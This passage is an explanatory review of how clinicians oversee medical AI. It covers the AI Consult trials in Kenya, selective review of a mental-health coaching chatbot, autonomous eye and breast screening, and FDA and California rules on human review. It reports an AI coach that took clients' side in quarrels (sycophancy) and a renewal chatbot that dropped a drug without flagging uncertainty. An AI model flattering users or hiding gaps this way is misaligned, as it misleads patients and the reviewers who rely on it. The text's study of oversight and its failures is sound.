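At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians do the work first, and a tool called AI Consult checks what they write during the visit for mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a version built on the LLM GPT-4o. The clinicians were clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised year of practice.

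When a clinical officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, AI Consult shows a coloured light. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice she may open. Red brings up a warning that she must acknowledge before going on, although she can then leave her decision unchanged.

A clinician who has already met the patient and formed a view can check the AI's comment against her own evidence, and the patient is usually still there. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the tool. A specialist confirmed the defect.

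Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics in early 2025. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of 5,666 records. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The treatment result amounts to about seven fewer errors per 100 visits and implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, so most treatment errors remained. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

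The warnings did little by themselves. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, even though the software only recorded the comparison group's alerts in the background and never showed them. This was partly because the software had become so slow that alerts arrived late. Some clinicians also wrote up visits after the patient had gone to collect the medicines.

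Penda made the software faster and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. It also told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of red alerts left unresolved then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could easily have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Towards the end, the clinicians who ignored the most alerts began leaving more of them unresolved again.

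The timing of the check mattered too. Penda had considered running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but clinicians had usually explained the plan by then and were uncomfortable taking it back. g-AMIE avoids this problem by giving no advice before the review.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts rather than lose skill, at least over 11 weeks. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group.

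Errors were common even when AI Consult's final colour was green. The rating physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final colour for diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where the final colour for treatment was green. The rates for red were higher, at 46.2% and 68.1%. For the choice of tests, the colour made almost no difference, with errors in about 30% of visits whether it was green or not.

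*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether patients benefit when their clinician has AI Consult. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed about 9,300 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the rest. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

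Experts did judge the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts thought the clinicians' choice was justified only 28.4% of the time. Clinicians in this trial had no added incentives to use the tool. Their main failing was to pass over good advice, which can leave a patient as badly off as rubber-stamping bad advice.

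*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a similarly modest effect. The risk in the clinician's first notes disappeared completely in 8.0% of encounters. Clinicians took up harmful and helpful suggestions at different rates, and the study calls for local guardrails.

The median visit in the later trial lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult. Having the AI check a clinician's work therefore adds almost no time, but it doesn't save any either, because she still does the whole job. The design suits a clinic that wants better decisions but offers little to one that hopes to renew prescriptions with fewer doctors.

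### Links from each statement to its source

If the AI has to do the work, its draft can at least show where each statement came from. Clicking "no new medicines" could play that part of the interview, and clicking "potassium normal" could open the dated laboratory report.

Links to sources make verification quicker. In Lijo's model of checking as a search, a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error will catch 18% of errors if she spends one minute on each case. If links cut the average search to one minute, she will catch 63% in the same time. This improvement depends on her using the links, and it applies only to errors that can be found by checking a source.

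There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians follow such links. The closest studies put the source material on the same screen as the draft, so nobody had to click. Physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's notes beside a transcript corrected the invented details, and those in the chronic-disease report study, who had charts beside the text, felt they had to check everything. Both groups knew they were in a study and had few cases to review. Penda's experience suggests that an optional link would work less well in a busy clinic, since many of Penda's clinicians clicked past a red warning they couldn't avoid seeing.

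A hospital could log how often reviewers open the links to source passages, especially for statements that matter, such as doses and allergies. It could also insert deliberate errors to test whether opening the links helps reviewers catch them. A reviewer may click, see that a passage exists and not notice that it differs from the AI's statement. Links can also reassure reviewers who never open them, because they make the text look well sourced.

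An omission has no link because the draft has no sentence to attach one to. The woman on lisinopril mentioned "a water pill from the heart people", and a summary can leave this out and still have a correct source for everything it includes. A better screen would also highlight the parts of the transcript that the summary doesn't use. The doctor would have to skim some highlighted talk about parking and the weather, but the water pill would be highlighted too.

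### Sending some cases to people

Selective review gives reviewers fewer cases and tries to choose the ones that need human attention. Grow Therapy, an American mental health company, uses it for an AI coach that clients can talk to between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) describes how the company oversaw about 350,000 of these conversations in ten months. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

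Before launch, clinicians set limits on what the coach may do and tested it in simulated conversations. During each real conversation, a separate LLM checks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it finds a serious one, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist. Afterwards, another LLM scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers then review a subset. They prioritize conversations with safety events, low scores or unusual length, and also review a random sample of unflagged ones.

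If each conversation takes three minutes to read, reading 5% of 350,000 conversations would take 875 hours instead of 17,500.

Human reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues write that flagging captured "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but the ratio alone doesn't establish this. At that ratio, software that flags a share x of all conversations catches 4x/(1 + 3x) of the poor ones. Flagging 5% of conversations would catch about 17% of the poor ones, and catching half would require flagging 20%. The report gives neither the share flagged nor the number of problems missed, although the random sample should let the company estimate both.

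The reviewers found patterns that nobody would have seen in a single case. The coach tended to take the client's side in quarrels with other people, and this grew worse over long conversations. Engineers reduced how much of the earlier conversation the model could use, and later scores improved. Reviewers also noticed that the safety software was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, so the company adjusted the software's thresholds.

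Selective review may also help with rare errors. If the invented renewal clinic sends its doctor only the 130 cases with a red light, more than one in four (35) will be wrong, and people are better at finding errors when they are that common. If she catches 80% of them and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct renewals she sees, about 24 renewals will end up wrong, compared with 39 when she reviewed everything. But 15 of those 24 will have gone to the pharmacy unreviewed.

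Those 15 errors are the danger because the software was confident about them. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India that Vedadi and colleagues describe, passes questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives. This works when the software can detect that it doesn't have an answer. The renewal chatbot dropped the water pill without registering any uncertainty, found nothing else wrong and would have scored the case as routine. A third of AI Consult's green lights had treatment errors behind them, which shows how common false reassurance can be.

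A clinic can reduce this risk by choosing cases for review based on facts that don't depend on the AI's confidence, such as the patient's age or the number of drugs she takes. A rule that a doctor must review every patient with a recent prescription from another clinic would have caught the spironolactone if the pharmacy record listed it. Such rules also send doctors many harmless cases, and each one takes a few minutes to review.

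### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers think for themselves before they can accept what the AI proposes. Much of the interest in using it with AI goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions. Their 199 online participants tried to reduce the carbohydrates in meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it to appear, and others saw it only if they asked.

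Participants relied less on the AI's wrong suggestions with these designs than when it simply gave its answer and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a problem for hospitals that need their doctors' goodwill. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

Later evidence from medicine is mixed. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who answered first did no better than the others. The endoscopists who judged videos before seeing the AI's answer mostly kept their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. People tend to stick to an answer once they have given it, which protects patients if the reviewer is usually right where the AI is wrong but harms them if the AI is usually more accurate.

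Whether a reviewer can answer first also depends on the task. Anyone can form an opinion of a plate of food by looking at it, but a doctor needs the facts of the case before she can decide on a renewal. She can either take them from the chatbot's summary and judge an incomplete case, or gather them herself and do the work that the clinic gave to the AI.

Making a reviewer stop also doesn't ensure that she thinks. AI Consult's red warning blocked the clinician until she acknowledged it, but this changed little in the first month. A more useful version might require the reviewer to enter one fact that she can find only outside the AI's account. Before approving a lisinopril renewal, for example, the doctor could have to enter the date and result of the last potassium test from the laboratory system. If each entry takes 15 seconds, sixty renewals would use 15 minutes of the hour she has for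 them. She would see if the result was old or missing, but she wouldn't learn about the water pill.

### Matching designs to failures

| Design | Failure it addresses | Result so far | Clinician's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning lights | Trusting a persuasive wrong answer | Scores 7.6 points higher | Seconds, plus closer checks of red cases |
| Advice held back until review | Patients acting on unreviewed advice | Invented details corrected, diagnoses seldom improved | About 60% of a text consultation |
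| AI checks the clinician | Reviewers without evidence of their own; possibly loss of skill | 13% fewer treatment errors, no proven benefit to patients | About the same as an ordinary visit |
| Source links | Slow verification | Little direct evidence | Depends on how many links she opens |
| Selective review | Rare errors and long queues | Flagged conversations four times as likely to be poor | Only the chosen cases |
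| Answering first | Anchoring on the AI's answer | Mixed | From a minute to the whole task |

A clinic can combine these designs. The renewal chatbot could hold back its decision, mark the parts of the interview it didn't use, and send every patient with a new prescription to a doctor. The doctor would then have a fair chance of finding the spironolactone in the case described here.

None of the designs can supply a fact that nobody collected. If the patient forgets to mention the water pill and the pharmacy record doesn't show it, the transcript, the links and the warning light will all be consistent with a safe renewal. AI Consult can at best remind a clinician to ask. The designs also offer little protection against a mistake that the AI and the reviewer share, and LLMs added as checkers may make the same mistake.

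Warnings also don't reduce the time it takes to act on an error. If rejecting a renewal still takes eight minutes and approving it takes one, a doctor who acts on a red light will fall behind. Penda got its clinicians to act on warnings partly by giving them time and help to change how they worked. A clinic that buys the software but leaves its doctors with sixty renewals an hour shouldn't expect the same result.

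## When is it safer to stop reviewing every case?

A clinic that can't give its reviewers enough time or evidence could stop asking them to review every case. If the AI is accurate enough, the drawbacks of weak review can outweigh the benefit of catching some errors.

Once the AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer's false overrides outnumber the errors she catches, according to the break-even formula. Review also takes her away from other patients. In the hour she spends approving renewals, she could see four people for fifteen minutes each, and some of them may be sicker than anyone in the queue.

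A review step can also make it seem less urgent to prove that the AI is safe on its own. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises Michigan law professor Nicholson Price's view that this is happening in the United States. FDA guidance says that a product should give clinicians enough information about the patient to review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment. This leaves much of the safety work to clinicians, who can't see some of the faults. Price cites an algorithm for finding pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's surroundings. A radiologist at a second hospital would see occasional wrong answers and could easily attribute each one to a difficult image.

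The case for removing the doctor's approval step depends on evidence that the AI makes few serious errors on its own, because removing the step doesn't make an AI with an unknown error rate safer. Price wants regulators to ask for that evidence.

### Testing the AI without the doctor

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that doctors are poorly prepared to make sure an AI works for the patient in front of them. In the long term, he would have the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, because it might have to work where there is little medical expertise. Once it was on the market, experts would audit random samples of its work.

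The first part would change what a trial measures. Suppose an AI gets 8% of cases wrong, and doctors never overrule it when it is right. If its developer tests it with specialists who catch three quarters of the errors, the trial will report an error rate of 2%. In a busy clinic where doctors catch only a quarter, patients will face a rate of 6%. A test of the AI alone would show the 8%, and the regulator could then decide whether that is acceptable in a town without a specialist. Where doctors keep reviewing cases, the regulator would also need a test of the doctors and the AI together, because the AI's own error rate doesn't show whether the doctors improve on it.

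Price expects clinicians to stay in the loop for a long time in many settings. Until that changes, he wants hospitals to tell them what they are there to do. He told Michigan Law that explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from double-checking its accuracy. A hospital that gives its doctors time only to explain results shouldn't claim that they also check them.

A single clinic's audits could easily miss a rise in the AI's error rate. Suppose a clinic audits 200 random renewals a month, and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The auditors should expect four errors a month instead of two. But they would find four or more in about one month in seven even if nothing had changed, and after the doubling they would still find fewer than four in over 40% of months. A regulator or a large company could pool samples from many clinics and detect the change much sooner.

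Complaints won't make up for reviewing fewer cases. Price (2026) writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI's errors often go unnoticed, and that the usual reports to regulators don't cover worse performance in particular groups of patients.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

The AI system IDx-DR has screened for diabetic retinopathy in primary care clinics without case-by-case review since 2018. In this condition, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong.

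A clinic staff member takes four photographs of the patient's retinas. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough, and if they aren't, the staff member tries again or uses drops to widen the pupils. A second algorithm looks for signs such as small haemorrhages and decides whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, she goes to an eye specialist; otherwise, she comes back for another test in a year.

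The specialist examines everyone the AI flags, so a false alarm means an extra appointment for the patient but shouldn't lead to unnecessary treatment. Nobody checks the patients it clears, so their safety depends on the AI's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it flags.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Operators had four hours of training. The researchers compared the AI's answers with a specialist reading centre's, which were based on wider, three-dimensional photographs and scans of the retina's thickness. Of the 819 people with full results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the AI flagged 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others (90%). It missed 25 people, but it flagged all 16 who had the most advanced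 form of the disease. The paper's affiliations include IDx, which made the system. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the FDA in any field of medicine.

The AI misses one case in eight, but ophthalmologists may miss more. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get their eyes examined as often as they should. Suppose 200 of a clinic's patients have the disease. If half of them see an eye doctor who finds 73% of cases, 73 people get a diagnosis. If the clinic photographs 80% of them and the AI finds 87% of cases, 139 do. Requiring an ophthalmologist to confirm every negative result might find a few more, but it would bring back the shortage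 the AI was supposed to relieve.

Results since the trial have been good on average, but they vary. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* pooled 15 real-world studies of various systems, found in a 2023 search, and reported a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the AI clears) of 92%. But *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that a later version of IDx-DR, tested on Dutch patients, had a sensitivity of 91% by one grading standard and 68% by another. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was only about 62% to 64%. In Spain, however, another system used autonomously cut clinicians' workload more than fourfold without missing a sight-threatening case.

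A system's overall detection rate can hide a condition that it usually misses. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a different system in an Indian public clinic. The system detected 78.9% of the disease that needed referral but only 26.5% of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can destroy sharp vision. A system that works alone also has to detect when a photograph is too poor to grade, and this one mostly failed to. Human graders judged the photographs of 50 eyes too poor to grade, 21 of them from eyes with cataracts, while the software rejected only four of the 686 eyes in the study.

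IDx-DR did better at this in its pivotal trial, where it gave no result for 33 people because their images were poor. Ten of them, almost a third, had the disease, so a clinic that treated a missing result as a negative one would have missed them.

The patient also has to see the specialist. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* describes uptake as suboptimal. If the AI flags 87% of patients with the disease and only half of those flagged go to the appointment, fewer than 44% of patients with the disease get the care they need. Doing without a human reader may even increase uptake. According to *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, patients seem more likely to follow up after an AI result than after manual grading, because the clinic can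 explain the result and arrange the referral while they are still there.

A negative result can also mislead patients, who may reasonably think they have had a full eye exam. In the pivotal trial, six people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, but the AI didn't flag them because it wasn't built to look for glaucoma.

### One radiologist instead of two

Researchers have tested the smaller step of removing one of two human readers in breast screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this arrangement or to one in which an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious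 areas for the radiologists.

About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That makes about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, which fits the 44% reduction in reading work that the trial measured.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI helped detect more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

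Cancers that appear between screening rounds are a good test of whether the reduced reading missed anything. Lund University counts 82 of these in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Some of the additional cancers could be of that kind.

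In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is strong evidence for dropping the second reader when the AI's score is low, but no evidence about dropping both readers. The trial measured how radiologists and the AI performed together, so its results already reflect any cancers that radiologists missed because they trusted the software too much.

Researchers have only indirectly studied letting AI clear mammograms without human review. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study that applied an AI to old Swedish mammograms and assigned those with the lowest scores to a "no radiologist" stream. The study suggested that AI could halve radiologists' work. In ScreenTrustCAD, a later trial described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI alone would have detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence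 interval from 93% to 104%. Radiologists also read those mammograms, so no woman's result depended on the software alone. A trial of full autonomy would have to clear some women without a human looking at their mammograms. These results make such a trial easier to justify, perhaps starting with the mammograms that score lowest.

### When adding a person lowers the score

If the AI is better than the doctor reviewing its answers, she may make them worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to a later JAMA essay, about a fifth were in medicine. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

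When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which participants had an AI's help to look for fake hotel reviews and to identify birds, and the AI was equally accurate at both tasks.

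*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists three newer studies that compared doctors alone, LLMs alone, and doctors using LLMs: two trials by Goh and colleagues with GPT-4, and one by McDuff and colleagues with a version of Google's PaLM 2.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabrera: identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Cabrera: spotting fake reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
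| Goh, 2024: diagnosis, six vignettes | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025: management, five vignettes | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025: right diagnosis among ten, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Careful doctors do not always improve on an AI. In the 2024 diagnosis trial, a doctor who copied GPT-4's answers without reading them would have scored about 92%, assuming she got the same answers from it as the researchers did. The doctors who used their own judgment averaged 76%.

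The same policy would be a mistake in a clinic. Every vignette came with the relevant facts already gathered and arranged, which is much of a doctor's work. An LLM that scores 92% on such cases will still approve the lisinopril if it no longer has the record of the water pill. The doctors in these studies were also solving cases with an AI's help rather than reviewing its finished work.

Average scores can also hide dangerous answers. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a test of 31 LLMs on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The models gave advice that could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and those that did well on medical knowledge tests were only moderately more likely to do well on NOHARM. A doctor whose review lowers the average score by a few points could still be worth having if she stops the worst mistakes.

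A 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues tested the LLM o1 on 76 emergency cases from real patients. Using only text, o1 gave the right or nearly the right diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. The study didn't test physicians and the AI together, so it can't show whether a reviewer would have helped.

The meta-analysis has weaknesses too. It compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two scored higher alone, and the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance, so the combination looks slightly worse than it is. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's proposal, so the results are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. The combination tended to show gains on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher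 ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of the ratings were high for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 64.6% for physicians' own writing and 53.3% for the AI's.

How the doctor and the AI divide the work could matter as much as how good each of them is. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies. In that analysis, clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it, one handing off to the other, as happens when a doctor uses a button to approve the AI's work.

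### The case for AI alone

The JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which Zeke Emanuel co-wrote in August 2026, draws the boldest conclusion from this evidence. It argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who correct its errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". The essay directly disagrees with Robert Wachter, who had called AI-only care medicine's "economy class".

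*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) argues that doctors would make things worse because they distrust algorithms even when they know the algorithm is more accurate, and because their own skills may fade as they rely on it. It compares medicine with chess, where the best teams of people and computers could beat a computer alone until about 2017. But a chess program has complete information about the board, and everyone agrees on who won, while the renewal chatbot has only the parts of the patient's life that somebody has recorded or mentioned.

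The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Two of its four authors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The meta-analysis the essay relies on is independent of them, and their financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that medicine has often improved something measurable without helping patients. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, where diagnoses and treatment plans improved on paper but treatment failed about as often as without it. The trial is a good reason to measure patient outcomes before replacing anyone, though it isn't evidence against an AI working alone, because clinicians were using the AI.

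### Decisions without one right answer

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard give a different answer in a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes from it at length. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases, but say that deciding what to do about the diagnosis is different because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take.

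Guidelines favour a blood thinner to prevent a stroke in an 84-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. But she may fall often, live alone and fear bleeding after a fall more than a stroke. An AI could list these facts and estimate both risks, but Parsons and Rodman would say that somebody still has to help her choose and answer for the choice. They describe the doctor's lasting role as accountability, or "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". They add that a doctor who expects to see the patient again will weigh the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.

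This is a better argument for keeping doctors than the claim that they catch errors. It is also a reason for caution about the management scores in the table, because scoring requires an answer key, and Parsons and Rodman deny that such decisions always have one. But their evidence is weaker than their reasoning. They don't show that patients do better when the person deciding is accountable for the result, and fear of blame can also push doctors towards unnecessary tests and treatments.

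Parsons and Rodman write that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision". A doctor who approves sixty renewals in an hour isn't doing that for most of them, so their argument doesn't defend the approval button either. Their position allows an AI to read retinal photographs alone, as long as a doctor has time to talk to the woman who is afraid of falling. A clinic that moved its doctors from routine approvals to conversations like that one might satisfy both Price and his critics.

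### Conditions for letting the AI act alone

Autonomy is easiest to defend when the task is narrow. IDx-DR takes four photographs and gives one of three answers (refer, retest in a year, or no result), so a trial can cover most of the inputs it will receive. A chatbot that renews prescriptions has to handle anything a patient might say, including descriptions of a drug like "a water pill from the heart people". Restricting it to a few drugs makes the prescribing simpler but doesn't make the conversations much more predictable.

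Someone also has to be able to check whether the AI was right. Experts can grade a photograph again, and blood sugar readings soon show whether an insulin dose is working. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. A clinic could audit that kind of AI from the readings alone. It would learn much less from auditing the advice given to the 84-year-old woman, because even a stroke wouldn't prove the advice wrong.

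The harm should be reversible, and slow enough for someone to notice it in time. If the AI misses early retinopathy, the patient will often still be treatable at next year's test. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar within hours, so insulin dosing fits this condition poorly, although it fits the previous one well. For lisinopril with spironolactone, a monthly audit could come too late, so the clinic would also need an automatic check before the patient gets the drug.

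The clinic must know how often the AI makes errors on patients like its own when no doctor corrects them. The Dutch and Indian results show how much that rate can vary with the place, the grading standard and the kind of error. The clinic should set a separate limit for dangerous errors before the test. It should also measure the error rate of the care its patients get now, for comparison.

To stop reviewing every case safely, a clinic needs an AI that passes on the cases it can't handle and enough staff to take them. It can test whether the AI does this by feeding it blurred photographs, contradictory histories and interviews with a missing answer. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, warn that an AI that escalates too many harmless cases will overload its human reviewers. They suggest having stronger models look at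 doubtful cases first and sending people only the unresolved or high-risk ones. This would save time, but if the stronger model has the same blind spot as the first, the case will never reach a person.

Audits need a random sample, evidence from outside the AI, and an auditor who can switch the system off. How often reviewers agree with the AI proves little by itself, but auditors can use that rate once the clinic knows how accurate the AI is. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer, told Knowable Magazine that if an AI is 95% accurate and a radiologist accepts 99 of its 100 results, someone should talk to that radiologist. If the AI was as accurate as usual on those cases, the radiologist accepted at least four wrong results.

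Zabolotnii and colleagues propose giving an AI more independence in stages. At first it only flags problems, then it makes recommendations that people review, and finally it acts within strict limits under continued supervision. They don't say how much evidence each stage should require. Utah's pilot also has stages, but it tracks the number of cases and agreement, which don't measure the error rate. Wachter and Emanuel, who disagree about how good AI-only care will be, joined Alon Bergman in another JAMA piece to call for licensing autonomous AI much as states license doctors, Axios reports. A licence could set the missing evidence thresholds, and a regulator could revoke it.

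The invented renewal clinic could start by releasing renewals without a doctor's review only for patients who take a single drug, have a recent normal potassium result in the laboratory system and have no new prescriptions in the pharmacy record. Ordinary software can check these three conditions without relying on the chatbot's summary. Doctors would spend the time they saved on the other patients, including the woman on lisinopril, as long as the pharmacy record listed her spironolactone.

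## What does the law ask of the reviewer, and who answers for a missed error?

Several American and European rules depend on a person reviewing what software produces, but they differ in what counts as review. Some require only that a person be able to check the output, while others require the reviewer to consider particular evidence. None of the rules described here requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

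### American device law

The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January, explains the four conditions such software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
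- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to her.
- Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition requires only that checking be possible, not that anyone check or that the checking be effective. A developer can meet it by supplying the right material, and the software doesn't become a device if busy doctors never read that material. The FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs, explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and tell the clinician when data are missing. It adds that some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

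The FDA also says that a recommendation should be based on inputs that include all material information. The renewal chatbot did not meet this standard when it left out the water pill.

The guidance does account for automation bias. Under it, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because people rely on software more when they have to act urgently. According to the National Law Review, the revision removed most of the older language under which such software automatically failed the third condition. The FDA now considers urgency and the level of automation when judging whether a clinician can review the advice. But this covers only urgency that comes from the patient's condition. It doesn't help a doctor who has one minute to review a lisinopril renewal because her clinic gave her sixty in an hour, since the renewal itself can wait a day.

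Software that gives one specific instruction normally fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that drafts a treatment plan for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. A chatbot that sends a doctor the recommendation "renew, 90 days" might also qualify. If the clinic removed the doctor's approval step, no professional would review the recommendation and the developer would probably lose this exemption, so the step can benefit the developer even if the doctor never catches an error.

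Software that makes recommendations to patients still counts as a device, so the argument that the chatbot is not a device would be weaker if it also told the woman to keep taking her tablets.

The FDA may come to rely less on the reviewer. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the paper proposes stricter expectations for devices that matter more clinically or act more independently. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its competence in clinical use, a process loosely modelled on medical training. This approach resembles Nicholson Price's idea of testing the AI without counting on a doctor to correct it.

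### Insurers' denials in California

California has a stricter rule for decisions about medical necessity. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do that. That reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

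The law therefore requires an actual review. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds with PxDx, which is too little time to consider 50 medical histories. An insurer wouldn't escape the law by saying that its software is too simple to be AI, because the law also covers algorithms and "other software tools".

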